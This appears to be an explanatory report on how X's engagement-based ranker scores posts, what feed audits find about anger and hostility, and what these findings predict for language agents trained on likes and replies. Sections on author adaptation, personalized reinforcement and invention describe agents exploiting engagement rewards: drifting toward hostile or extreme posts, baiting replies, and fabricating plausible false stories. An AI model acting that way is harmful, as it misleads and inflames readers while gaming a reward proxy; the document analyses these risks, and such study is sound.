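# What audits of recommender systems predict about language agents that optimize engagement

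## What engagement ranking measures and what a language agent adds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the few items a person will see from a large collection. Social media platforms use recommender systems to fill their feeds, and most large platforms order posts by the reactions they expect from each user, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. An engagement signal is an action like these that a platform records and treats as evidence of interest. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by a score built from predicted signals. Critics suspect that it shifts feeds toward outrage, hostility and extreme views. Researchers have tested this by auditing feeds, which means recording what platforms show to volunteers or to accounts run by the researchers' software, and their findings conflict.

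Engagement signals can also steer a language agent, a system that uses a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write more of it) to compose and publish posts or replies. Its operator can adjust it according to how people respond. How far the audits of feeds apply to such agents depends on what a ranker computes and how much of that carries over when software writes the posts instead of sorting them.

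Both uses assume that people's actions show what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe engagement-based ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, meaning what users appear to want, judged by their actions. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what users say they want to see when asked. Someone may read a quarrel between strangers to the last reply and then say, truthfully, that they would rather have seen something else. A ranker that learns only from what they read will show them another quarrel.

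### How a feed ranker scores a post

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the best-documented case because the company published much of its ranking code in March 2023. According to Twitter's engineering post about the system, each request for a feed began with about 1,500 candidate posts, drawn from hundreds of millions. On average, half of the feed came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user did not follow. The system found posts from accounts the user did not follow mainly by looking at what people with similar interests had engaged with. A neural network then used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate how likely the user was to take each of ten actions. The system ranked the posts by these estimates, applied filters and rules for variety, and mixed in advertisements.

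The score that sets the order is a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, who rebuilt the ranker for a simulation, write it as

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. The probabilities are forecasts, which the network learns from past behaviour and which can turn out right or wrong. The weights are a decision by the company about how much each reaction is worth.

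In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. If only these three actions are counted, a post A that a given user has a 0.02 probability of replying to, 0.01 of reposting and 0.10 of liking scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33. Post B, with probabilities of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.20 for the same actions, scores 0.19. The user is twice as likely to like or repost B, but A ranks well above it, and more than four fifths of A's score comes from the 2 percent chance of a reply.

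X published new weights on 13 August 2026. The reply weight changed to 5.0, and the repost and like weights stayed the same, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release. Post A now scores 0.16 and post B 0.145, so A's lead shrinks from about 76 percent to 10 percent. If the other two weights stay fixed, B outranks A once the reply weight drops below 4.

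The weights have changed again since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a late-2026 thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, gives the like a weight of 0.708. If the reply and the repost have kept their August weights, B now ranks above A.

| Weights for reply, repost and like | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5, 1.0, 0.5 (2023) | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 (August 2026) | 0.16 | 0.145 |
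| 5.0, 1.0, 0.708 (late 2026, if only the like changed) | 0.181 | 0.187 |

A post's score also depends on who wrote it. The August code multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the poster. If that applied to post A, it would score 0.12 and rank below B. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated walk-through of the same code, the reply weight for original posts rises from 5 to 20 when the user and the poster follow each other. If that applied to post B, it would score 0.22 and rank above A.

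The sum has no term for what a post says, so anger, hostility or falsehood can raise a score only by raising the predicted reactions. Platforms do add separate rules about content, and one of X's covers a form of engagement bait, which is an explicit request to like, comment, share or follow. Mick found labels in X's code for posts that ask for replies in this way, and X says that predicted replies don't count toward the score of a post with that label. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

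The weights in X's August code multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of actions other people have taken. A user's report of a post has a weight of −234, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. Antipov notes that the predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Doubling a post's score also does not double its audience. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that a score affects reach only through repeated rounds of users reacting and the system responding.

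Narayanan's larger complaint is that the code alone cannot explain why a feed favours some kinds of content. The trained network and the user data behind it stayed private, so outsiders could not run the ranker and watch what it did. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reported a similar objection to the code X published in early 2026. The August release added training code, but with synthetic data in place of real user behaviour.

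### Amplification and the chronological baseline

Auditors therefore study the feed from outside, and they need something to compare it with. The usual choice is the chronological baseline, the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. X offers its users a feed of this kind, so the comparison is with something people can actually switch to. Amplification is how much more often a kind of content appears in the ranked feed than in the baseline:

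amplification = (share in ranked feed ÷ share in baseline) − 1

If hostile posts make up 12 percent of someone's ranked feed and 8 percent of the baseline, amplification is 0.5, or 50 percent. A negative value means the ranker shows less of that content than the baseline does. Amplification can be high even when the absolute change is small. A rise from one post in a thousand to two is 100 percent amplification, but few users would notice it.

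Some audits report a difference in averages instead. Milli and colleagues divide the difference between the two feeds' averages for each outcome by that outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, in the chronological feed. This puts anger, partisanship and other outcomes on a common scale. The result is not a percentage, so 0.2 SD does not mean "20 percent more".

Whichever measure an audit uses, the baseline reflects whom people chose to follow. A person who follows angry accounts has an angry baseline, so their feed can be full of anger even when amplification is near zero. Milli and colleagues also note that there are two possible explanations when a ranked feed contains more emotional posts than the baseline. The ranker may be exploiting a reflex, or the user may like the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow and would pick them by hand if the platform allowed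 it. Comparing the two feeds cannot separate these explanations, so the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see each post.

The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, while the baseline does not, so measured amplification combines the effect of sorting with the effect of a wider pool of posts. A system that inserted strangers' posts at random would still appear to amplify hostility if strangers were more hostile than the people the user follows.

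Both the ranked feed and the baseline show posts by people who have had years to learn what does well on the platform. If a ranking system rewards angry posts and everyone starts writing more of them, anger rises in both feeds, and the ratio between them may hardly move. An audit that compares the two feeds at one moment largely misses this change in what authors produce, called the supply response. The supply response matters a great deal for language agents because they write content themselves.

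### What studies count as harmful content

Public debate tends to conflate several kinds of content. Outrage is anger at something a post's author regards as a moral wrong. Out-group animosity is hostility toward people on the other political side. Toxicity is rude or abusive language, whatever the subject. Partisanship is how strongly a post leans to one political side, while extremity is how far its position is from the political mainstream. Falsehood means that a post's claims are untrue.

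A post can be outraged, toxic, political, extreme or false without having the other qualities. An angry, accurate account of a landlord who kept a deposit expresses outrage but isn't political. A post abusing a referee can be toxic without being political, a courteous essay in favour of abolishing elections is extreme but not toxic, and a cheerful post claiming that a fruit cures diabetes is false but not outraged. An audit that finds a ranker favours one of these qualities therefore doesn't show that it favours another. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) scored toxic, polarizing, political, right-leaning and left-leaning content on X separately, and found that the ranked feed did not favour all five.

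The measurements are rougher than the definitions. Milli and colleagues asked each participant to place a political post on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right) and took the distance from zero as its partisanship, so the score partly reflects how extreme the post is. They asked directly whether the post's author was expressing animosity toward the participant's out-group. Because readers can misjudge an author, they also asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions, and its labels led to broadly the same results.

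Falsehood is harder to measure because nobody has checked a post's claims when a ranker first scores it. Li and Gao instead judge the source by matching the links in a post against lists of websites with good and bad records for accuracy. This gave them labels for about 2.2 percent of the 40 million posts in their collection. The method doesn't label a false claim posted without a link, and it counts an accurate article on a disreputable site as low-credibility.

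### Selecting posts and writing them

A ranker chooses among posts that already exist. If none of the 1,500 candidates for a request is hostile, no set of weights can produce a hostile feed. A language agent can write new posts, including ones no user would have written, easily try hundreds of variations, and fit a reply to one person's last remark. It is limited by its training, its instructions and any checks the operator has put in place. When the most engaging posts available to a ranker are hostile, an agent might also find a harmless post that is just as engaging.

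The two systems also receive different information. A ranker estimates how one viewer will react to one post. An agent's operator usually sees totals after publication, which depend on the ranker as well as the readers. In Li and Gao's simulation, the expected number of likes on an active post is its exposure multiplied by the probability that someone who sees it will like it, so an agent can raise the total by increasing either factor. If a post does well, the operator can't tell from the count alone whether readers liked it more than usual or the ranker spread it further. An agent that learns from such counts therefore adapts to the platform's weights as well as its audience, and a change like the one in August 2026 could alter what it learns even if the readers stayed the same.

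### Three ways to fit an agent to engagement

The simplest method is for the operator to put earlier posts and their like counts in the prompt and ask for another post like the successful ones. This doesn't change the model itself, so the examples stop influencing its output once they are removed from the prompt.

An operator can also have the model write several drafts, use a second program to score each for expected engagement, and publish the one with the highest score. This is in effect a small ranker applied to the agent's own writing. Suppose that 5 percent of the model's drafts are hostile and that the scorer always ranks a hostile draft first. An agent that writes one draft per post will publish a hostile post 5 percent of the time, while one that chooses among ten independent drafts will do so 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of the time. Choosing among ten drafts can make a kind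 of post at most ten times as common as it was among the drafts, so a model that never drafts anything hostile will never publish it.

Training a model on engagement removes that limit because it changes the model itself. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, such as posts that drew many replies, so that it writes similar text more often. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, such as the engagement it drew. Training then makes the kinds of text that earned high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, a rare kind of post can become the usual one, and the model keeps writing that way even when the prompt doesn't mention engagement.

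All three methods need a usable signal, but most real posts get little engagement. In Li and Gao's collection of posts and replies about the 2024 American election, the average post drew 39 likes, but the median post drew no likes and only 17 views. An agent with only a few dozen posts would mostly be learning from random variation. Its operator can pool results from many accounts, train a program to predict engagement from past posts, or use an audience simulated by language models. With a predictor or a simulated audience, the agent can also improve its score by exploiting its mistakes, without necessarily getting more engagement from real readers.

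## Theoretical reasons engagement rewards could favour hostile content

Neither a ranker's score nor a count of likes has a term for hostility, so a reward built from either can favour hostile posts only if hostility changes how people react, who reacts or what authors write. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several ways this could happen. Most of their models concern feeds, and few mention hostility. They deal with videos that are hard to stop watching, extreme news or badly made articles, so applying each model to hostile posts requires an extra assumption, and applying it to a language agent requires another.

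### Impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without really wanting to. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, though the guest may wish they wouldn't. The paper models the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and goes straight on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 is deliberate and decides whether to open the app, and whether to continue when a post has not appealed to System 1.

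Three properties of the content matter. Its value, v, is what an average post is worth to System 2, and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. Its span, q, is the probability after each post that System 2 still wants more. Its moreishness, p, is the probability that a post hooks System 1. If the user opens the app, the expected session length T and the expected benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

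S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that System 2 wants, and the second covers the posts the user reads after having had enough. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user reads five posts on average and gains 5 units of benefit. If p rises to 0.8, the user reads nine posts on average but gains only 1 unit. If p stays at zero and q rises to 8/9 instead, the user also averages nine posts but gains 9 units. A platform that records only session length cannot tell the last two cases apart.

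At p = 5/6 the user reads ten posts and gains nothing, and beyond that point the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit. They also give a case in which more moreish posts are also more valuable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

This favours hostility only if hostile posts hook System 1 more often than they please System 2, and the model does not establish whether they do. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) offers some indirect support. It reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The study excluded people without this gap, so it cannot show how common the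 gap is, and it measured the reliability of sources, not hostility.

An agent that replies to people can affect moreishness with each sentence it writes, for instance by ending every message with a jab that is hard to leave unanswered. An operator who only counts messages cannot tell whether a long exchange is a useful conversation or a quarrel that one party may regret, and a platform that counts posts has the same problem.

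### Overactive extremes

People with extreme views may react more often than moderates, so their tastes count for more in a ranking based on engagement. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model this in *Ranking for Engagement*. Users want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user and each news item has a position on a line, and the positions cluster around the truth. The platform ranks items by popularity, and users are more likely to click on items near the top. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a "highlight" (a like or a share) adds a further η.

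In the model, users highlight only items close to their own position, and users far from the centre are more likely to highlight. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a user is a highlighter is zero at the centre, 39 percent at 1 SD from it and 86 percent at 2 SD. Moderates are more numerous, but so few of them highlight that highlighters are most concentrated about 1.2 SD from the centre on each side.

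As η grows, these people increasingly decide what everyone sees first. When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, engagement rose, the distance between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8, and the average distance of clicked items from the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6.

The result depends on who highlights. If everyone is equally likely to do so, a larger η pulls clicks toward the centre, where most users are, and engagement still rises. Germano and colleagues support their assumption that people with extreme views highlight more with data on more than 10 million American Facebook users. People at the two ends of the political spectrum shared a disproportionate amount of national and political news, but not of sport and entertainment. The mechanism should therefore be much stronger for politics than for those topics. It favours extreme content, and would favour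 hostile content only if people with extreme views reward hostile posts more than moderates do.

A feed like X's has partial protection because its ranker estimates each viewer's reaction separately, but an agent that publishes one post for everyone and learns from the total number of likes does not. Suppose that 90 moderates and 10 people with extreme views see each of the agent's posts. A moderate post gets a like from 2 percent of the moderates and none of the extreme group, or 1.8 likes on average. An extreme post gets a like from 30 percent of the extreme group and none of the moderates, or 3 likes on average. Training on likes therefore favours the extreme post, even though no one in 90 percent of the audience liked it. A simulated audience in which every reader casts one vote would remove this bias, but one fitted to real like counts would reproduce it.

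### Signal substitution

A weighted sum lets a surplus of one reaction make up for a shortage of another. At X's 2023 weights, a one-point rise in the predicted percentage chance of a reply made up for a 27-point drop in the predicted chance of a like, however unlikely a reply was. Li and Gao argue that this helps content from unreliable sources. They classify likes and reposts as instant reactions, which take one click, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment) as thoughtful responses, which take some reading and writing.

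Among posts with the same total engagement, the average share of replies in the combined count of replies, reposts and quotes was 33.0 percent for low-credibility posts and 46.4 percent for high-credibility posts. The count excludes likes, which were about equal. These figures come from real posts about the 2024 American election. The rest of the study is a calibrated simulation, so it changed no real user's feed. Li and Gao trained a small reconstruction of the 2023 ranker on the same collection and tuned the simulation until its reply counts resembled the real ones. They then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through it 100 times under each scoring rule.

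Changing the weights hardly helped. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3 percent ranked low-credibility posts higher relative to high-credibility ones. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no detectable difference. Li and Gao instead propose scaling down a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. This lowered the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones by 37.8 simulated views per post, compared with about 101 views for a post with a median score. At the settings they recommend, low-credibility posts lost between 5 and 8 percent of their share of exposure, and expected engagement did not fall.

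Some of Li and Gao's own checks suggest that substitution is only part of the explanation. Ignoring likes and reposts, which leaves only quotes to substitute for replies, achieved just 6.9 percent of the threshold's effect. A comparison threshold based on likes and reposts fell short of the proposed one by only 12.1 views, so it apparently produced about two thirds of the same shift. Much of the benefit may come from applying any steep threshold, since high-credibility posts draw more engagement overall. On the real platform, low-credibility posts received about a third as many views on average as high-credibility ones. The advantage they describe is therefore relative to what low-credibility posts would get under a stricter rule.

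The connection to hostility is weaker still. Angry or disgusted language tilted engagement toward reposts less than a quarter as much as a link to a low-credibility site did. The threshold also did not push down posts with misleading claims any more than other posts. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) makes nearly the opposite assumption about quotes. In its Twitter example, offensive posts attract quotes and well-made posts attract plain reposts. If that is right, a rule that requires replies and quotes would let hostile posts through.

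A ranker is limited to the mix of reactions that human posts draw, but an agent rewarded with a weighted sum of reactions can specialize in the one that is easiest to increase, which might be replies to an insult or to a simple question. Li and Gao expect their threshold to resist manipulation because replies take effort to write, but that protection is weaker when language agents can write the replies too.

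### Author adaptation

Immorlica and colleagues also let the pool of posts respond to the ranking. In their model each author chooses how much quality to put into a post and how many gaming tricks, such as clickbait or offensive language. Both raise engagement. Quality is expensive and readers like it, while tricks are cheap and readers dislike them. The platform shows each reader the most engaging post that the reader would still be willing to read. In the Twitter example, a reader's benefit is

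u = quality − tricks/t + α

where t is the reader's tolerance for offence and α is the benefit of a post with neither quality nor tricks. Readers skip a post if u is negative, so authors supply just enough quality to keep them. With t = 2 and α = 1, an author who uses 4 units of tricks needs 1 unit of quality, and one who uses 6 needs 2. At equilibrium, where no author can gain by changing course, the better-made posts are therefore also the more offensive ones.

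As a result, making tricks harder to use can lower the quality of what people read, because authors use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them. Readers can end up worse off than if the platform had picked at random from the posts they were willing to read. Once authors have adapted, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

Immorlica and colleagues checked the predicted pattern on survey data that Milli and colleagues collected from Twitter users. They used likes as a stand-in for quality and the anger that readers saw in a post as a stand-in for tricks. The rank correlation between the two was weak and mostly limited to political posts, where it was 0.09 in the ranked feed and 0.14 in the chronological one. Among other posts it was 0.05 and close to zero, respectively. The same correlations would appear if anger attracted likes regardless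 of quality.

Newer models include generative AI. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), AI reduces the effort of producing a post, and the result can be better or worse than human work. This could change the predictions of the clickbait model, which requires tricks to be the easier way to raise engagement. If a language model makes a good explanation easier to produce than an equally engaging provocation, authors have no reason to provoke. If it reduces the effort for both in the same proportion, authors can produce more of each.

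Other work concerns effort and variety. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes authors who save effort by letting a language model draw on other people's posts. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), no author strictly prefers to work by hand, and imperfect AI always distorts the mix of content. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies authors who compete with a platform's own AI and finds that the most successful have the most reason to withhold their work from it. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an AI search engine credits only the closest source, publishers may keep rewriting their pages indefinitely. None of these models includes hostility, so they help predict how readily authors adapt but not whether those authors become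 more hostile.

Of the six mechanisms, this is the one we have the clearest reason to expect to intensify with language agents. A human author learns slowly, has a reputation to protect and may refuse to write certain things even if they would attract engagement. An agent can adapt within a single training run, and its operator can then copy the result to thousands of accounts. Any reluctance it has comes from its developers' training, and engagement training can weaken it.

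### Personalized reinforcement

Small differences can grow when a system uses people's reactions to choose what they see next. In the model of Germano and colleagues, moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of a click by a fixed factor between 1 and 2. If the factor is 1.5 and two items are equally appealing, the upper one gets 60 percent of the clicks, and those clicks help keep it on top.

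Personalization gives each group its own feedback loop. Germano and colleagues model left and right users who each see their own side's ranking, in which the other side's reactions have weight λ. At λ = 1 both sides see the same ranking, and at λ = 0 each side's reactions affect only its own. Lowering λ raises both engagement and polarization, even if people with extreme views are no more active than anyone else. It has little effect on accuracy, because each side mostly sees fewer of the other side's errors but more of its own. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using a related model with parameters from experiments on people.

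Reinforcement amplifies users' existing tendencies. A feed may show more quarrels to a user who lingers over one and fewer to a user who scrolls past it, so personalization could widen the differences between users without making the average feed more hostile. For a language agent, the effect depends on whether it writes public posts or private messages. Every reader sees the same public post, so there is little to personalize. In a private conversation, the agent can adapt to each message, and feedback that takes a feed many sessions can accumulate in an afternoon. If the agent matches a user's irritated tone and the user writes more as a result, both may be writing more angrily by the tenth message.

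### Invention

Kleinberg and colleagues extend their comparison by imagining a host who can engineer chips with great precision to maximize how many the guest eats. The host represents a platform choosing from an enormous supply of posts. The image is almost literal for a language agent, because it can write new posts instead of only choosing from existing ones.

The difference between ranking posts and writing them matters most for factual claims. If no politician has insulted nurses on a given day, a ranker can show a story about one doing so only if a person has made it up. An agent can invent the story itself, with a plausible quotation and a hospital's name, and adjust the details until people respond. This argument assumes that readers react before they check, and that the reward does not fall when a claim turns out to be false. A like count usually meets the second condition, since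 few people later withdraw a like. How often models rewarded by audiences fabricate claims is a separate, empirical question.

An agent's ability to invent posts removes a limit on whatever content the reward favours. It does not by itself favour hostility, because the agent can also invent engaging posts that are harmless.

### What selection does to a weak correlation

All six mechanisms leave open how large the effect would be. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose an agent writes several drafts and publishes the most engaging one, and that engagement and hostility across drafts follow a joint normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and they are linked linearly) with a correlation of 0.2. Hostility then explains only 4 percent of the variation in engagement. On average, the chosen draft's hostility exceeds that of a typical draft by

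0.2 × the expected maximum of n standard normal draws

With ten drafts, the expected maximum is 1.54, so the selected draft is on average 0.31 SD more hostile than a typical draft. With 1,000 drafts, the expected maximum is 3.24 and the difference in hostility is 0.65 SD. If "severely hostile" means at least 2 SD above the average, selection raises the share of such posts from about 2 percent to 4 percent with ten drafts and 8 percent with 1,000.

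| Drafts per published post | Expected maximum (SD) | Added hostility, correlation 0.2 (SD) | Added hostility, correlation 0.1 (SD) | Severely hostile posts, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 8% |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Immorlica and colleagues found figures for anger and likes in political posts that are closer to the second-to-last column. Their figures also come from posts by different authors with different followings, so the correlation among one agent's drafts could be higher or lower.

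Selection from a fixed pool has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 drafts to a million would bring the winner only to about 0.97 SD. Repeated training can go further because it changes the pool. If the operator trains the model on its winning drafts, the next batch starts from a more hostile average, and the best of that batch is more hostile again. If each round shifts the average draft all the way to the previous winners, and the spread and correlation stay the same, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten add 3.1 SD, while choosing once among 100 drafts adds 0.5 SD. In practice, drafts tend to become more alike during training, which slows the drift, and operators often penalize a model for moving far from its starting point.

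The correlation is unlikely to stay the same, either. Researchers measure it on ordinary posts, and an optimizer soon moves outside that range. Suppose that a post h SD more hostile than average gains 0.2h − 0.05h² SD of engagement. The correlation among ordinary posts is still 0.2, but the gain peaks at h = 2, and posts beyond h = 4 get less engagement than average ones. There are good reasons to expect such a peak. Mild scorn for the other side may amuse people who would mute or report an account that called for violence, and moderators remove the worst posts before they collect many reactions. The most engaging posts may be jokes or astonishing news with no hostility in them. A correlation from an audit can therefore suggest whether training will make posts more hostile at first, but not how hostile they will eventually be.

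### Retention

According to the opposing theory, hostile posts draw more reactions today but drive people away over months, so a system that maximizes long-term use would learn to avoid them. Kleinberg and colleagues' own model gives this some support, since a user whose sessions keep getting longer eventually quits "cold turkey". Immorlica and colleagues likewise suggest that ranking by engagement may fail to keep users when platforms compete.

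Which feed gets more engagement can depend on how long engagement is measured, as an invented example shows. Two feeds start with the same number of users. People spend 60 minutes a day on the hostile feed, but 5 percent of them leave each month. They spend 50 minutes a day on the milder feed, and 3 percent leave each month. The hostile feed gets more use in any test that lasts a few weeks. By the tenth month the milder feed is getting more use, and by the twenty-second its total minutes since the start are also higher.

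The evidence so far covers only the short run. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from users for six weeks and found that those users spent less time on the platforms. This finding supports the first half of the theory, that toxicity holds attention, but the experiment was too short to test the second half.

People who would be better off leaving a platform may not be able to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, System 2 correctly estimates the average net benefit of a visit, and the user stays away when it is negative. But *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 60 percent of social media users have trouble with self-control. The paper models two platforms that compete through the share of harmful but engaging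 content they show. Someone whose friends are all on one platform may also stay despite the feed.

A platform's incentive to show harmful content also depends on how it earns money. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if it keeps them online longer. If users pay a subscription instead, the incentive disappears, because harmful content lowers what they are willing to pay. This result no longer holds when people value a platform for the other people on it.

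Whether a language agent is rewarded for keeping readers depends partly on who loses them when they leave. A company that sells a chatbot by subscription loses a customer, so it has a reason to reward long-term use if it can wait months to measure it. But if an agent posts on someone else's platform, such as X, and its insults help drive a reader away, the loss falls on X and every other account the reader followed, while the agent keeps the replies it has already collected. Even a platform that optimized perfectly for retention could host thousands of such agents, each trained on this week's reactions.

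## Audits comparing ranked and chronological feeds on X

X is convenient for testing these theories because anyone with an account can switch between an engagement-based feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". But the platform has changed its owner, name and ranking weights since researchers began comparing the two feeds, so findings about the ranker from one year may not hold the next.

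### Twitter's own experiment

The largest comparison came from Twitter itself. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used a long-running experiment in which the company kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. The group numbered about two million, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the platform. Because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, differences between the users could not explain differences in what the groups saw.

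In most of the countries that Huszár and colleagues studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources over left-leaning ones. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the political extremes more than the mainstream.

That last result fits poorly with the model of Germano and colleagues, in which people with extreme views react more often and so shift the ranking toward their own tastes. It doesn't refute the model, because party is only a coarse measure of how extreme a post is. Mainstream politicians can write extreme posts and fringe parties can post about routine matters, so a ranker could favour extreme posts while treating extreme parties like any others.

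Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after this experiment. The main audits since then all use data from the period of Musk's ownership.

### Ten posts from each feed

Milli and colleagues collected their data between 11 and 27 February 2023, when X was still called Twitter and about a month before it released its ranking code. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied each participant's ranked feed while a screen hid it from them, and a separate query fetched the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers excluded advertisements and asked participants about the first ten posts from each feed, in random order.

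Ranked posts expressed more anger than chronological ones by 0.47 SD, about twice the difference for sadness (0.22) or anxiety (0.23). Partisanship and out-group animosity were each higher by 0.24 SD. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Milli and colleagues set their hypotheses in advance and tested 26 outcomes. Every result that was significant at the 5 percent level remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

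Readers reported feeling angrier after ranked posts than after chronological ones, by 0.27 SD overall and 0.37 SD when the posts were political. They also felt a little sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected ranked posts to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankers partly on whether people come back, and people should be more likely to return to a feed that makes them feel good. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support. A single sitting is a poor test of that reasoning, though, because a feed that annoys someone may take months to drive them away.

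After reading ranked posts, participants felt worse about their political out-group by 0.17 SD and better about their own side by 0.08 SD than after reading chronological ones. They answered right after reading each post, so these results don't show whether the feelings last. Testing that would require experiments that change people's feeds for weeks.

Around the same time, *Crowdsourced Audit of Twitter's Recommender Systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, according to Milli and colleagues. Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit said they wanted ranked posts slightly more than chronological ones overall (by 0.06 SD), but wanted ranked political posts less than chronological political posts (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform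 with the ranked feed. The ranked feed therefore held people's attention longer even though they wanted its political posts less, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use. The overall preference for ranked posts suggests that the ranker did better with nonpolitical posts.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. About 53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent of the Twitter users in a national election survey. This is less of a concern because partisanship and animosity increased among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants. Rating twenty posts in a row also differs from scrolling, where one memorable post may affect a user more than the average of ten.

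### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each participant based on what they said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts that the participant had rated: 1 if the participant wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want posts like it. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

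Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile, but nearly all of that drop came from removing posts by the other side, including attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

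Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate choice, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it.

A small change to the method worked much better. Each post could receive only one of three scores, so many of the twenty posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts with less out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply without the feed filling with posts from the participant's own side. Many participants must therefore have given hostile and civil posts the same score. Breaking ties never replaces a post with one the participant rated lower, so the new feed was no worse by the participants' own ratings.

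The pool of posts was very small, and about half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranker. Participants might have welcomed courteous posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. A platform with 1,500 candidates per request might find such posts, and a language agent could write them.

### Automated accounts after the 2024 election

Morosini and colleagues used 1,120 automated test accounts instead of volunteers. The accounts ran on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o controlled each account, following a prompt that described one of 14 fictional Americans by age, gender, race, education, location and political type. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on each feed. For each post, the model could like it, follow its author, open its replies or ignore it, and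 the prompt encouraged it to engage with at least one post in five. Together the accounts viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
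| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

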